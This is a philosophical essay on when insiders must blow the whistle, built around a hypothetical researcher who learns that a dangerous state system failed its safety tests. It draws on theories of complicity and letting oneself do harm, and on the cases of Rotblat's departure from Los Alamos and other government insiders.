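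Office also affects whom an employee should tell. Dutch law, for example, requires civil servants who learn of certain crimes by officials to report them to the public prosecutor, but not to the press. Boot, in *Classified public whistleblowing*, says that making secrets public violates role obligations, among other things. The sociologist Max Weber held a stricter view, that a civil servant's honor lies in carrying out orders as conscientiously as if he agreed with them. Mark Bovens answers that loyalty to superiors is only provisional and that officials ultimately owe loyalty to the public interest and the democratic process. Even if Bovens is right, an official should not necessarily publish. Molewijk lists service to the general interest and confidentiality as duties of the same office, and a report to an authorized body can satisfy both.

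Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch government wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud over childcare allowances. According to Molewijk, this continued for years before civil servants began to ask critical questions, resist contributing to the work and, in some cases, leak documents. By then, many families had lost jobs and homes, and some had lost custody of their children. The case supports the Deontic view to the extent that routine reporting might have stopped the harm earlier. But some officials eventually thought they had to leak, which suggests that an ethics of office also needs a last resort.

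Jing objects that the Deontic view works only for organizations that are already transparent and function well. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA need secrecy and must be ready to commit wrongs, so nobody can expect them to hold themselves fully to account. When self-correction fails, the duty falls on individuals again. This objection is serious where the wrongdoing is official policy, but weaker in Mara's program, because a program can keep secrets from the public and still investigate complaints. Her managers are hiding the results, which suggests that somebody above them might act on the findings.

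Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, criticizes a related account of office by Ceva and Ferretti, and would reserve whistleblowing as a last resort rather than make it common practice. They may partly disagree because they use the word "whistleblowing" differently, since it is sensible both to make internal reports routine and to treat leaks to the press as a last resort. Santoro also argues that Ceva and Ferretti do not adequately distinguish between degrees of involvement in corruption. That matters for Mara, because office alone would give her the same duty as a colleague of equal rank who had never touched the system.

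Employees of private companies raise a further difficulty. As Boot (2019) points out in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, Edward Snowden worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, not the government. Dutch civil servants actively accept obligations to the public by swearing an oath when they take up their posts. A contractor's researcher may have signed only a secrecy agreement, which requires her to keep quiet but doesn't specify when she should speak. If a role's function determines its obligations, however, someone who runs safety tests for the state should report a failed test whether she works for the government or a contractor. It is still unclear from her contract how much she agreed to risk by reporting it.

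### Blame and punishment for staying silent

*The ethics of whistleblowing* (Bellaby, 2017) makes the boldest claim about insiders in secret organizations, that intelligence staff who witness unjustified harm have a duty to blow the whistle and can be blamed and punished if they don't. Bellaby argues that intelligence agencies' secrecy and intrusive powers are justified because they protect the political community, so an agency that is itself the source of harm undermines its reason for existing. He adds that staff who could have prevented the harm become complicit by letting it continue.

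Bellaby nevertheless allows personal cost to limit the duty. If it is too great, the duty becomes a right, and the employee may speak but need not. If the harm to others is extreme, the duty returns. Physical or mental harm to the agency's targets easily outweighs a purely financial loss to the whistleblower, but a colleague's incompetence or financial mismanagement does not. Only greater harm to someone else, or lesser harm to many people, outweighs a threat to the whistleblower's life, liberty or autonomy. Senior staff have a stronger duty because they can see more of what the organization does and have more power to act.

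On these terms, Mara's ten-year sentence would probably not release her, since the system is likely to kill many people. Bellaby thus favors a ceiling that rises with the harm. His account does not support the claim that complicity alone raises the ceiling to the level of the negative duty's, because even an employee whose silence would help the harm continue may keep quiet if the backlash is severe enough relative to the harm.

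Bellaby applies the account to the CIA's torture of detainees after 2001, which a US Senate committee later documented. Interrogators and staff at the detention sites had first-hand knowledge but little power to dissent. They could also cite fears for their physical safety while abroad, though the duty would return once they were safe. Bellaby places the greatest blame on managers at headquarters, who ordered the harsh methods to continue even when interrogators on site reported that detainees were cooperating. Exposing the program would have exposed the managers too, but he thinks the harm was too extreme for that risk to release them from the duty. He also blames political leaders who knew, or who failed to investigate when they had a duty to.

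These verdicts are plausible, but they show little about silence itself. The managers could have ended the torture with an order, and the interrogators were carrying it out. Most of the blame they deserve is for torturing people, and it is hard to tell how much their silence adds. A better test would be an analyst who had no part in the program and happened to read its cables. On Bellaby's account, her duty is weaker because her responsibility is low, but the extreme harm could still require her to take a serious risk.

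Punishing silence is harder to justify than blaming it, because the law may also punish disclosure. Boot knows of no country that gives people a legal right to protection from retaliation for disclosing classified material to the media. Britain's Official Secrets Act denies members of the security services a right to make such a disclosure even as a last resort. If a government could imprison Mara for publishing the tests and also punish her for not publishing them, she would have no lawful choice. Punishing her for not using a safe, authorized channel would be fairer. Even if no such channel existed, other people may still blame her for keeping quiet if they think prison was not too much to ask of her.

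### Davis and Boot on complicity

The safety officer's duty comes from his post. Mara's most distinctive reason to speak comes from her work, which is part of the system. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, builds a theory on reasons of this kind, partly to avoid the paradoxes he found in the standard account. An employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of the public, when:

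1. she learned it through her work for an organization;
2. she is a voluntary member of the organization;
3. she believes that the organization, though legitimate, is engaged in a serious moral wrong;
4. she believes that her work will contribute, more or less directly, to the wrong if (but not only if) she does not reveal what she knows;
5. she is justified in holding these two beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

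Mara seems to meet all six conditions as long as she stays in her job. The cleaner fails the fourth, because nothing he does contributes to the deployment. Under the theory, Mara may also begin with an oversight office if it can reasonably count as representing the public.

None of the conditions depends on what the employee would lose or requires that disclosure be likely to prevent harm. As Jing explains, complicity on this view is a moral wrong whatever its consequences, so the point of disclosure is to avoid taking part. Davis thus avoids the paradox of burden, because a duty not to take part in wrongdoing isn't limited to small sacrifices, as a duty of easy rescue is. But the conditions set no higher limit either, so they leave open whether an employee must go to prison, lose her family or die to avoid being complicit.

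The theory also applies to people who speak after the harm has happened. Davis tests it on Boisjoly's testimony about the Challenger disaster. By testifying, Boisjoly could still refuse to take part in any attempt to mislead the investigators.

Boot applies the idea of complicity to the state in *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, arguing that civil servants' complicity in government wrongdoing can oblige them to disclose it. They carry out the government's policies and keep its departments running, so they are often not bystanders to what it does wrong. In his encyclopedia article, Boot asks whether the personal risks make whistleblowing supererogatory rather than obligatory. Complicity helps answer this, because a person who has contributed to a wrong can't describe her help to its victims as pure generosity. But it doesn't show that she must take every such risk.

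Davis's employee must speak to stop her work from contributing to harm, while Boot's civil servant must remedy a wrong. The civil servant can owe a remedy even if her silence adds nothing to the harm, and she may still owe it after leaving her job. But remedying a wrong means doing something for other people, so a duty to bear heavy losses to avoid contributing to harm does not automatically require her to bear equally heavy losses to remedy it.

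Kline thinks Davis's theory is useful mainly as a contrast that helps people understand the standard theory, including why whistleblowing needs a moral justification. Innocent employees can lose their jobs when someone exposes their company. If the disclosure is meant to prevent greater harm to others, that aim can be weighed against those losses, but it is less obvious why other people should bear them to free one employee from complicity.

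Davis has a partial reply to Kline's objection that complicity cannot explain why the public protects whistleblowers. The public may protect them because their disclosures prevent harm, even if each whistleblower's duty has another source. Similarly, a city pays for ambulances to save lives, but a particular driver must turn up for work because he agreed to. However, the public would also want to protect the cleaner if he reported the tests, and under Davis's theory he has no duty to report them. A duty to prevent harm must explain what the cleaner owes, and complicity could at most explain why Mara owes more.

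### Whether disclosure inherits the higher ceiling

Davis's theory suggests an argument that would largely remove the asymmetry for insiders:

1. Mara must accept heavy losses rather than contribute to grave harm.
2. If she does not expose the tests, she will contribute to grave harm.
3. So she must accept heavy losses rather than fail to expose the tests.

If the argument succeeds, the prospect of prison would excuse the cleaner from publishing the tests but not Mara, because her duty to expose them would be part of her duty not to contribute. However, the second premise is true if Mara stays silent and keeps working, but it may be false if she stays silent and resigns. Resigning may be enough to end her contribution, just as someone who has lent his van to robbers can end his part in the robbery by taking back the keys instead of calling the police.

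If the purpose is to stop contributing, and resigning would achieve it, then *N* is only what Mara would lose by resigning. Under the higher ceiling, she may well have to give up her career, but she would not have to publish the tests and go to prison, because she could stop contributing by resigning and would lose less. She may still have a duty to publish, but it would be a positive duty with the lower ceiling.

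Exposing the tests might not end her contribution either, since she could report them and then go back to improving the system. Davis's fourth condition allows for this with the words "but not only if". So in many cases, disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop contributing.

There are exceptions, because resigning ends some contributions and not others.

| How the employee is connected to the harm | Does resigning silently end the contribution? | What would |
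|---|---|---|
| She is still improving the system | Yes | Resigning or transferring |
| Officials rely on a safety statement she signed | No | Telling those officials that the statement is wrong |
| Her job is to report failed tests, and she has left one out | No | Reporting the test |
| Her finished research is already in the system | No | Perhaps nothing, unless disclosure stops the deployment |
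| She only knows about the tests | There is no contribution to end | Not applicable |

Suppose Mara had signed a statement that the system passed its tests, believing at the time that it was true. The statement remains in the file after she resigns, and officials may approve the deployment because of it. By leaving it uncorrected, she lets her own assurance keep removing a barrier to the harm. The second premise is therefore true even if she resigns, and the duty to correct the statement plausibly has the same high ceiling. But she owes the correction to the people who rely on her signature, and if she can reach them, she need not make it public. If the managers blocked every message to those officials, publication might become the only way to withdraw her assurance, and the threat of prison would then be a much weaker reason for keeping quiet.

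The safety officer can't escape his duty by resigning as soon as he finds the failed test, just as the guard in York's village would not keep her promise by giving up her post when she saw the attackers coming. The officer's job was to pass on such results, so officials who hear nothing from him may conclude that there was nothing to report. If he leaves the entry blank and then resigns, the blank entry will go on misleading them and, like Mara's signature, make his silence part of the concealment.

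Finished research is a harder case. Mara can't take back an improvement colleagues have already built into the system, so her work may contribute to deaths long after she leaves. But her staying silent wouldn't add to that contribution. Exposing the tests might prevent the deaths, so disclosure looks like a rescue from a danger she helped create. What she owes for her past work is a further question.

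The argument from complicity also assumes that disclosure does not contribute to harm. If a published file gave away the system's design, Mara would be helping other people do harm. She would then have one negative duty to disclose and another not to, and the higher ceiling would not determine which she should follow. Boot's proposed legal defense for whistleblowers reflects part of this concern. The full defense requires that the disclosure be in the public interest, a last resort, and made in a way that minimizes harm. A person who failed either of the last two conditions would normally still get a reduced sentence, but the disclosure would not be justified.

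### Silence as complicity

So far, Mara's silence has counted as complicity only when it helped to cause or conceal the harm. Donohue, in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, thinks this is too narrow. In one example, Benedict sits on the board of a corporation that he knows is doing something seriously wrong, but he says nothing to the other board members, regulators or the media. His silence may make no difference, and he may not mean to support the wrongdoing, so accounts based on causation or intention don't easily explain why he seems complicit.

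Donohue argues that people have duties concerning what others believe and decide, and that failing in such a duty is enough to make someone complicit in the wrong it concerns. Lying and encouraging someone to steal are familiar failures of this kind. Benedict fails in such a duty because his role on the board requires him to object. Donohue also proposes a broader duty to take reasonable care that one's conduct, including what one leaves unsaid, does not lead others to form or confirm false beliefs.

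Conduct can mislead because it expresses a view. In another of Donohue's examples, Betsy drives Adam to a bank, knowing that he is going to rob it. Even if she tried earlier to talk him out of it, she acts as though the robbery were permissible when she drives him, because helping Adam could count as a reason to drive only if the robbery was permissible. Similarly, if Mara knows about the failed tests and goes on improving the system, she acts as though deploying it were acceptable, whatever she says to friends. If she resigned silently, she would at least stop expressing that view. But if she told everyone that she was leaving to spend more time with her family, she might confirm their belief that the system was safe.

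This account explains why an insider's silence can matter more than a stranger's. Nobody expects a cleaner to comment on the system, so nobody takes the cleaner's silence as evidence about it, but officials may well think that a researcher would have spoken up if something were badly wrong. Sanford Goldberg defends a similar assumption about conversations, that people who stay silent when someone makes a claim do not object to it. But the assumption is less reasonable in a program that punishes dissent, where fear explains silence equally well. The more Mara would lose by speaking, the weaker her silence is as evidence for people who know what she is risking.

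On Donohue's account, a person who stays silent is complicit *because* she had a duty to speak and failed in it. We therefore cannot tell whether Mara's silence is complicity until we know whether she had to speak despite the threat of prison. If that threat releases her from the duty, her silence does not make her complicit. So even if silence can be complicity without causing anything, it would be circular to cite her complicity as the reason that the high ceiling applies and she must go to prison.

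Donohue's view of these duties also takes into account what people would lose by fulfilling them. It draws on Jennifer Lackey's work on a duty to object to false or harmful claims. Lackey compares this duty to charity, which does not require people to give on every occasion. Whether someone must object in a given case depends partly on what others are doing and on her social position, since objecting is riskier for some people than for others. A junior researcher may therefore have to say less than a director. Lackey also holds that the duty "does not depend on the likelihood of acceptance", so Mara could owe an objection even to officials who would probably ignore it. This gives her a reason to tell them about the tests before she leaves, if she can do so without great loss, but it does not show that she must go to prison to tell everyone else.

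## Responsibility for work already done

If Mara resigns and says nothing, she lets a danger she helped create run its course. Philosophers call this *letting oneself do harm*, and they disagree about whether it is closer to doing harm or to allowing it.

### The poisoned teapot

In the standard example, Poisoner, a woman has this morning put lethal poison in a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. He will drink the tea and die unless she warns him now. Failing to warn him would not be a second act of killing, but she can still keep what she did this morning from being a killing by warning him in time. As Hanna observes in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015), letting the victim die would "retroactively" make it true that she has killed.

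The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two tests that Hanna applies to such cases. In the first, the poisoner can either warn her one victim or save five strangers from drowning. Someone who has to allow either one death or five should normally allow one, so if failing to warn the victim were merely allowing a death, the poisoner ought to save the five. Intuitively, though, she must warn her victim.

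In the second test, five people are about to drink from the teapot. The poisoner can reach them in time only by driving down a narrow mountain road, where an innocent person is lying unconscious. Someone who has to kill either one person or five should kill one. So if failing to warn the five were the same as killing them, she ought to drive over him. Intuitively, though, it seems wrong for her to do so. Letting oneself do harm therefore seems harder to justify than allowing harm, but easier to justify than doing it.

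Both tests weigh some people's lives against others', whereas a cost ceiling concerns the agent's own losses. The first test is still relevant to the ceiling, because if the victim's claim on the poisoner outweighs the needs of five strangers, it can plausibly require a larger sacrifice from her than a stranger's need could. The second test doesn't show how large that sacrifice can be, because the man on the road's right not to be killed for the sake of her victims doesn't protect her own career or even her life.

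In Woollard's snakebite case, Bob may drive off to save himself instead of stopping a boulder that will kill Victor. If Bob had knowingly set the boulder rolling, it is hard to believe that he could still leave Victor to die. Kamm's claim that it would be permissible to kill Smith to revive the boy Smith drowned supports the same conclusion. A culpable person may have to lose as much to undo a killing as to refrain from one, even though she is not permitted to kill a third person to undo it.

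### Persson's dilemma

The philosopher Ingmar Persson uses cases like these to attack the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In one of them, you pushed Vic earlier, and he will fall into an abyss unless you give him a hand. Haji, in a review of Persson's *From Morality to the End of Reason*, sets out the reasoning for a related case, in which a muscle spasm is about to make you fire a gun. For Vic at the edge, it runs as follows:

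1. It would be wrong to kill Vic now.
2. You are permitted to let Vic be killed now, because saving him would cost you too much.
3. If you let him be killed, you let yourself kill him.
4. So you are permitted to let yourself kill him.
5. But if it would be wrong to kill him, it would be wrong to let yourself kill him.
6. So it would be wrong to let yourself kill him, which contradicts step 4.

Woollard, who also reviewed *From Morality to the End of Reason*, points out that defenders of the common belief can reject step 2. They usually claim only that people may *merely* let others die, and McMahan's definition of letting die excludes anyone who caused the victim's need for help. Likewise, if the threat of prison permits the cleaner to stay silent, it does not automatically permit Mara to stay silent, because she helped to put people in danger.

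Persson expected this reply and thought it led to a dilemma, because anyone who gives it must explain why a person's own past matters. One explanation gives priority to what she is doing now, which accounts for the blocked road. Persson found this priority mysterious and asked, "why should what we are doing at the present time have this special importance?" The other distinguishes oneself from others, which accounts for warning one's own victim before saving strangers. He thought this had an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence", since it asks people to care more about the rights violations they commit than about equally serious ones committed by others. Hanna's two tests make the problem worse, because a defender of the reply seems to need both explanations.

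Persson's own solution is to abandon the asymmetry. He holds that reasons to help can be as strong as reasons not to harm, and that people can be as responsible for what they let happen as for what they do. In his view, Mara's earlier work would not by itself mean she owes more than the cleaner, though both might owe a great deal. He concedes that this more demanding morality would have less authority over people than the one it replaced, because he thinks reasons of beneficence are weaker than reasons based on rights.

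Woollard defends both explanations. A person's present actions reflect her present decisions, whereas she can only limit the effects of what she has already done. That is why she may not kill to prevent her past act from becoming a killing. But her past still matters, because requiring her to deal with a danger she created does not put her at others' disposal in the way that a duty to rescue strangers from other dangers does. Woollard concludes that a person must make greater sacrifices to save someone whom her past behavior has endangered. She calls her replies sketchy, and they do not settle how much greater the sacrifices must be.

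### Unruh's mixed causal chains

Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change* (2021), analyses these cases as complicated causal chains, in which more than one piece of a person's behavior connects her to a harm. The poisoner's earlier act started the threat, and her present silence does not interrupt it. Unruh prefers to call the silence an unusual case of allowing harm, which is harder to justify than others because the agent's own earlier act is part of the chain. Treating the act and the silence as a single long act of killing would not explain why the poisoner may not drive over the man on the road. If the silence were instead put in a third category, which Unruh calls "dallowing", it would be unclear how far that category lay from doing and from allowing.

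Her explanation is that people have special obligations to those they have wronged, including by exposing them to danger. This partly answers the charge of self-indulgence. The poisoner should warn her victim first because he has a claim against her that the swimmers lack, not because she wants clean hands. Unruh accepts that defenders must still explain why this claim should count for so much. Enough other lives would probably outweigh it. If Mara had time to warn officials about only one system, and hers would kill ten people while another team's would kill ten thousand, she should surely warn them about the other team's.

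Hanna considered a similar explanation and rejected it, because people also seem to have special duties about harm they have not yet done. In his example, someone has a condition that will make her violent while sleepwalking. She ought to buy the expensive drug that cures it, even if donating the money would prevent much more harm. She has not wronged anyone yet, so she has nothing to make up for. Unruh replies that people can also have obligations to those they will foreseeably wrong. If she is right, a researcher who starts dangerous work already owes its potential victims some precautions, such as preserving the ability to raise the alarm later.

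Unruh argues that climate change has the same structure as the poisoned teapot. Past emissions will cause, among other things, a rise in infectious diseases unless somebody acts to limit the warming. Developed nations that caused much of the problem cannot meet their obligations just by keeping their present emissions low, because their past emissions still threaten people. Like a cut in emissions, Mara's resignation keeps her from adding to the danger but does nothing about the work she has left behind.

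The climate example also shows that organizations can let themselves do harm. Unruh imagines a government that funds coal-fired power stations and, fifty years later, can combat climate change. Different people are in office by then, but in an important sense it is the same government. Similarly, new managers of Mara's program could not disown the system just because their predecessors built it. Unruh contrasts a city council that bought faulty railway switchboards with an interest group that had no part in the purchase but could press the council to replace them. If the group does nothing, it merely allows the harm. The cleaner is like that group, while Mara is more like a member of the council.

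### What Mara owes after she resigns

Suppose that Mara has resigned and the launch is a month away. The system includes her improvements, and she can still warn the officials who will decide whether to deploy it. If she says nothing, they will probably go ahead. Like the poisoner, she can still interrupt a danger she helped create. But in her case the harm also depends on other people's actions, so her silence would let her past work *enable* harm.

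This difference matters because enabling harm seems easier to justify than doing it. If Mara had herself released an autonomous system that was still running when she left, her position would be almost the same as the poisoner's, and she would have to bear more to stop it. Some philosophers would further reduce what she owes for enabling harm. Matthew Hanser holds that removing a protection is morally equivalent to allowing harm, unless the victims needed something that did not belong to the agent. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues against such views, partly from cases in which people reasonably rely on an obstacle to harm staying in place. Officials may rely on a safety monitor in this way, so a researcher who switched it off and then left would have more to put right than a colleague who only noticed that it was off.

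What Mara knew when she did the work also affects what she owes. In one version of her story, she finished the improvements before anyone tested the system and had good reason to think it safe. She still has a special obligation. Unruh imagines a woman who blamelessly poisons several people because one of them had mislabeled a jar of arsenic. Once she learns this, it still seems that she should go back to save her victims before she helps strangers. Unruh compares her to Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite taking every precaution but should still take some responsibility for what he did.

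But people who are first in line for Mara's help are not entitled to unlimited sacrifice from her. If she contributed innocently, she has done nothing that would make a ruinous loss seem fair. The compensation ratings that Barry and colleagues collected suggest that innocently enabling harm adds little to what a person owes. However, John in their stories never had a chance to stop the cart after learning of the danger. Mara now has such a chance, and if she stays silent, she will knowingly let her innocent contribution take effect.

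In a second version, Mara read the failed tests and went on improving the system for three months before she resigned. She contributed knowingly, and she could have avoided the harm more easily by stopping. She can't fairly complain that warning people now would require a greater sacrifice than stopping would have, and the limit on what she must sacrifice to warn them is plausibly close to the limit for abstaining. In a third version, she did not read the results but ignored several signs that something was wrong. She was negligent, and her limit should fall between those in the other two versions.

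The size of Mara's part matters less to her duty to warn than to any duty to compensate, because several hundred contributors could split the compensation after a disaster but could not split a warning. She need not repeat a warning that a colleague has already given the officials, but she may have to warn them alone if everyone else stays silent. It would be better for many contributors to warn together, since managers would find it harder to punish fifty people than one. Mara may have to sacrifice less if she was replaceable. Barry and Øverland set a lower limit on what people must sacrifice when their contributions turn out to be unneeded, and that reduction plausibly extends to Mara's duty to undo her improvements if somebody else would have made the same ones.

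Delay increases what she owes. According to a review of their book, Barry and Øverland hold that someone who fails in a duty to assist stops being a bystander and begins to contribute to the harm, and that the sacrifice she must make grows with each further failure. Suppose Mara could have gone to the oversight office in March, when it would have listened and the risk to her was small, but she waited until only a dangerous disclosure could work. The danger would then excuse her silence less than it would excuse the silence of someone who had just found out. The same is true of the cleaner, so delay can make even a person who had no part in building the system responsible.

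Mara may also be unsure whether her work is part of the danger. Unruh discusses a Potential Poisoner, who can't remember whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either pour it away or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks that, intuitively, she may pour the tea away even if she is only 75 per cent sure that it contains poison. Barry (2005) argues in *Applying the contribution principle* that people who merely suspect they have contributed substantially to severe deprivation should try to address it. He would not demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, because mistakes that harm the victims are worse here than mistakes that burden the suspected contributors. A suspicion can require Mara to ask questions or alert an oversight office. It is a much weaker reason for her to risk prison, since she would be certain to suffer and might protect nobody.

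With thousands of lives at stake, Mara should probably accept losing her career to give a warning that is likely to work, even if she did nothing wrong. It is less clear that she must accept ten years in prison, though she has less reason to refuse than the cleaner does, and even less if she kept working after she read the tests.

### Repairs, withdrawals and warnings

If the poisoner pours the tea away before anyone drinks it, her victim is safe and she has met her special obligation to him without confessing. Mara's obligation to the people her work endangers also concerns their safety, so she could meet it by quietly fixing the flaw and confirming that the system is safe. She would not then have to go to prison to warn people about a danger that no longer exists. She may still have a separate civic reason to report the managers' deception.

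However, a repair is risky. Mara would have to keep working on the system, and a failed repair might only make it look safe enough to deploy. It could also replace one danger with another, which is the problem in Hanna's Two Buttons case. Someone who started a threat to five people last week has just pressed a button that will save them but kill one other person. She can now press a second button that would cancel both effects. Hanna suggests that she should, because it would be odd if she were forbidden to start the process that kills the one but allowed to let it continue when she could easily stop it. Unruh thinks one could also argue that she should not, because pressing it would put the five back in danger. It is safer for Mara to avoid this problem by having someone else test the repair before anybody installs it.

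A researcher who withdraws her results protects people only if the program cannot use them without her permission. Once colleagues have built an improvement into the software, withdrawing the paper that describes it does not change the software. The withdrawal may still be useful as a warning if the paper contains an error and the people who rely on it learn why she withdrew it. A retraction that gives no reasons will probably not stop a launch.

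Warning colleagues is enough only if they can stop the deployment and are likely to try. An engineer with no say over the launch is like a guest who hears about the poison but cannot reach the victim. Still, once warned, he can no longer contribute innocently. If several engineers then stop work or go to the oversight office together, each may face less retaliation than Mara would have faced alone. If they do nothing, she still has to warn someone with more authority.

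Mara should preferably report before she resigns. In another of Unruh's cases, Third Button, a person can disable the second button in advance, so that she can't reverse her decision later. Unruh observes that if people ought to undo their wrong actions when they can, it is equally plausible that they ought not to make this impossible. Resigning could have that effect, since Mara might lose access to the test file and to the officials who would listen to her. If she can stop improving the system without leaving at once, she should use the time to report.

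Mara's past work does not entitle her to endanger other people to undo it. Suppose the only effective warning would reveal how to build the system, and a hostile government would use the design to kill civilians. Those civilians are in the same position as the unconscious man on the mountain road, so Mara may not publish the warning, even if she is willing to go to prison.

### The objection from ruinous costs

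A critic may say that acting on these arguments would ruin people who did nothing wrong. Imagine a mathematician who published a training method ten years ago and now learns that Mara's program uses it. She never worked for the government and could not have foreseen this. Thousands of others may have contributed in similar ways. It seems absurd that each of them must give up a career or go to prison because of how others used their ideas.

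Tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, separates the duty to assist victims from the duty to compensate them, and this objection conflates the two. Legal Planet's page on *climate torts* states that people whose activities contribute to the risk of accidents, even innocently, have a duty to assist the victims. A driver who blamelessly hits a pedestrian would thus have to stop and call an ambulance, whether or not she had to pay for his injuries. Legal Planet's *Harmful Activities, the Duty to Rescue, and Climate Change* (2026) uses a duty to assist to argue for international funding of climate adaptation without first deciding whether the victims have a right to reparations. Similarly, the mathematician may have to pass on what she knows without being liable for everything the system does.

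A distant contributor will usually sacrifice little by passing on a warning. She has no duty to warn until she learns of the danger, and she probably has no secret documents to reveal. She could write to a legislator or explain publicly how her method might fail. People like Mara, who have access to classified evidence, face the heavy penalties, and few of them are distant contributors.

The objection is harder to answer in the case of the innocent insider. Had Mara happened to join another team, she would have owed no more than any other colleague who saw the results. According to Haji, Persson accepts a principle that luck cannot affect how much a person is to blame. That principle does not rule out luck affecting what she owes, and somebody has to bear the loss. The people the system would kill are as innocent as Mara and did not contribute to it at all. That is a good reason for her to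 bear more than a bystander, but not for her to bear as much as someone who contributed knowingly. So the objection succeeds against the claim that any past contribution raises the ceiling to the level for abstaining.

Researchers can also be at fault for not knowing how their work might be used. In interviews for *That's important, but* (2023), many computer science researchers avoided responsibility for the unintended consequences of their work, often without meaning to, because they believed the work was unlikely to do serious harm. Some relied on their applications for ethical review to identify problems, and researchers generally equated good intentions with doing less harm. A researcher who never asks how others might use her work has a weaker excuse than one who asked and got a false answer. Staff in classified programs may have a better excuse than either, since the program can forbid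 them to ask.

If knowledge increases what people owe, some researchers will prefer not to know. An engineer might avoid opening a test report because reading it could oblige him to risk his job. Barry's standard helps prevent this because it makes reasonable suspicion enough to create a duty to do something. The engineer who suspects what the report contains should read it or ask someone with the necessary authority to investigate.

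## Three government insiders: Rotblat, Ellsberg and Vanunu

Mara is easier to judge than a real insider because the example specifies what she knows and what is likely to happen if she stays silent. Joseph Rotblat, Daniel Ellsberg and Mordechai Vanunu had to guess at both. Each did secret government work and came to object to what his government was doing. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, and kept his reasons from the public for forty years. Ellsberg leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. To judge whether each man had a duty to speak, we need to know what he could have expected to lose at the time of his decision, which was sometimes very different from what he actually lost.

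### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Rotblat was a Polish physicist working in Liverpool when Germany invaded his country in 1939. He already thought a uranium bomb was possible, and after the invasion he proposed research on one to James Chadwick, who led the laboratory. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he explained that because he had started this work, he felt more responsible than colleagues who had been recruited to it. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes, Rotblat recalled that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb only to threaten retaliation, and that he never envisaged using it, even against the Germans.

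Rotblat joined Los Alamos, the bomb project's laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944 and had left by the end of the year. He first explained publicly why he left in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from that essay, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. The physicist Niels Bohr warned Rotblat about a nuclear arms race after the war. Rotblat also thought the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first, given how much time and money the Americans needed.

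That autumn, Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. In e-mails that The New York Review of Books describes, he said he decided to leave because of this news, not Groves's remark. He had kept working for about eight months after the dinner because he still could not be certain whether the Germans were working on a bomb.

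Leaving Los Alamos was frightening for Rotblat, but it did not ruin him. The intelligence chief there had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat proved that agents had invented many of the details, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. But Rotblat was vulnerable because he had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, even though Chadwick had given him permission. He also lost a box of research notes and letters on the journey home.

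He then returned to a good post in Liverpool. His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British physics in having him back. Rotblat suffered a larger professional loss a few years later, when he gave up nuclear physics for medical physics. Chadwick told him that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, but would never be elected if he moved. Rotblat became a fellow at 86.

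Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, and he recorded why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. If building the bomb was gravely wrong, that fear was a weak reason to stay, because the duty to abstain can plausibly require someone to give up a career. The scientists who wanted to save American lives had a better argument, since they denied that the work was wrong. Marnham points out in *Shadow of the Bomb* that a few leading physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused from the start to have anything to do with the bomb.

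Historians have questioned parts of Rotblat's story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports Brown's argument that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. They were in a dispute with the Americans over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris. Removing everyone who was not British from their team would simplify matters, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Brown also notes that after the war Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic program. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that his papers are inconsistent with some aspects of his account. Brown still considers Rotblat's departure noble. But if Chadwick wanted him to go anyway, Rotblat gave up even less by leaving, and we can learn little from his case about how much a person must sacrifice to abstain.

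### Whether Rotblat should have spoken

The intelligence chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning his main reason for leaving.

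Rotblat could not responsibly have gone to a newspaper in December 1944, because publication would have told Germany and Japan about the bomb and put many other people in danger. He did explain himself to his superior, Chadwick, who did not share his view.

The case that he should have told his colleagues is stronger. They already knew about the bomb, so he would have given away no technical secrets, and if enough of them had left, the work might have slowed. But when Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, everyone at Los Alamos knew that there would be no German bomb, and the project continued. Rotblat's news would probably have changed few minds five months earlier. He was also a foreigner whom security officers had just accused of spying, so he had good reason to take the threat of arrest seriously. He owed more than a bystander because he had helped to start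 the British research, but he was probably still permitted to stay silent.

The cover story is harder to defend. If Rotblat had left without explanation, a colleague might have wondered whether he had a moral objection, but the story about his wife made that less likely. The threat of arrest may excuse this deception without making it right. It was a fairly minor wrong, since he really was worried about her.

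That threat cannot explain why he waited until 1985 to tell the public. The bomb's existence was no longer secret after Hiroshima, and Rotblat said in the 1989 interview that he felt free to talk about these matters once he was back in Britain. For a long time he did not want to. He wrote the essay only when an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* made it a condition of granting a request from Rotblat.

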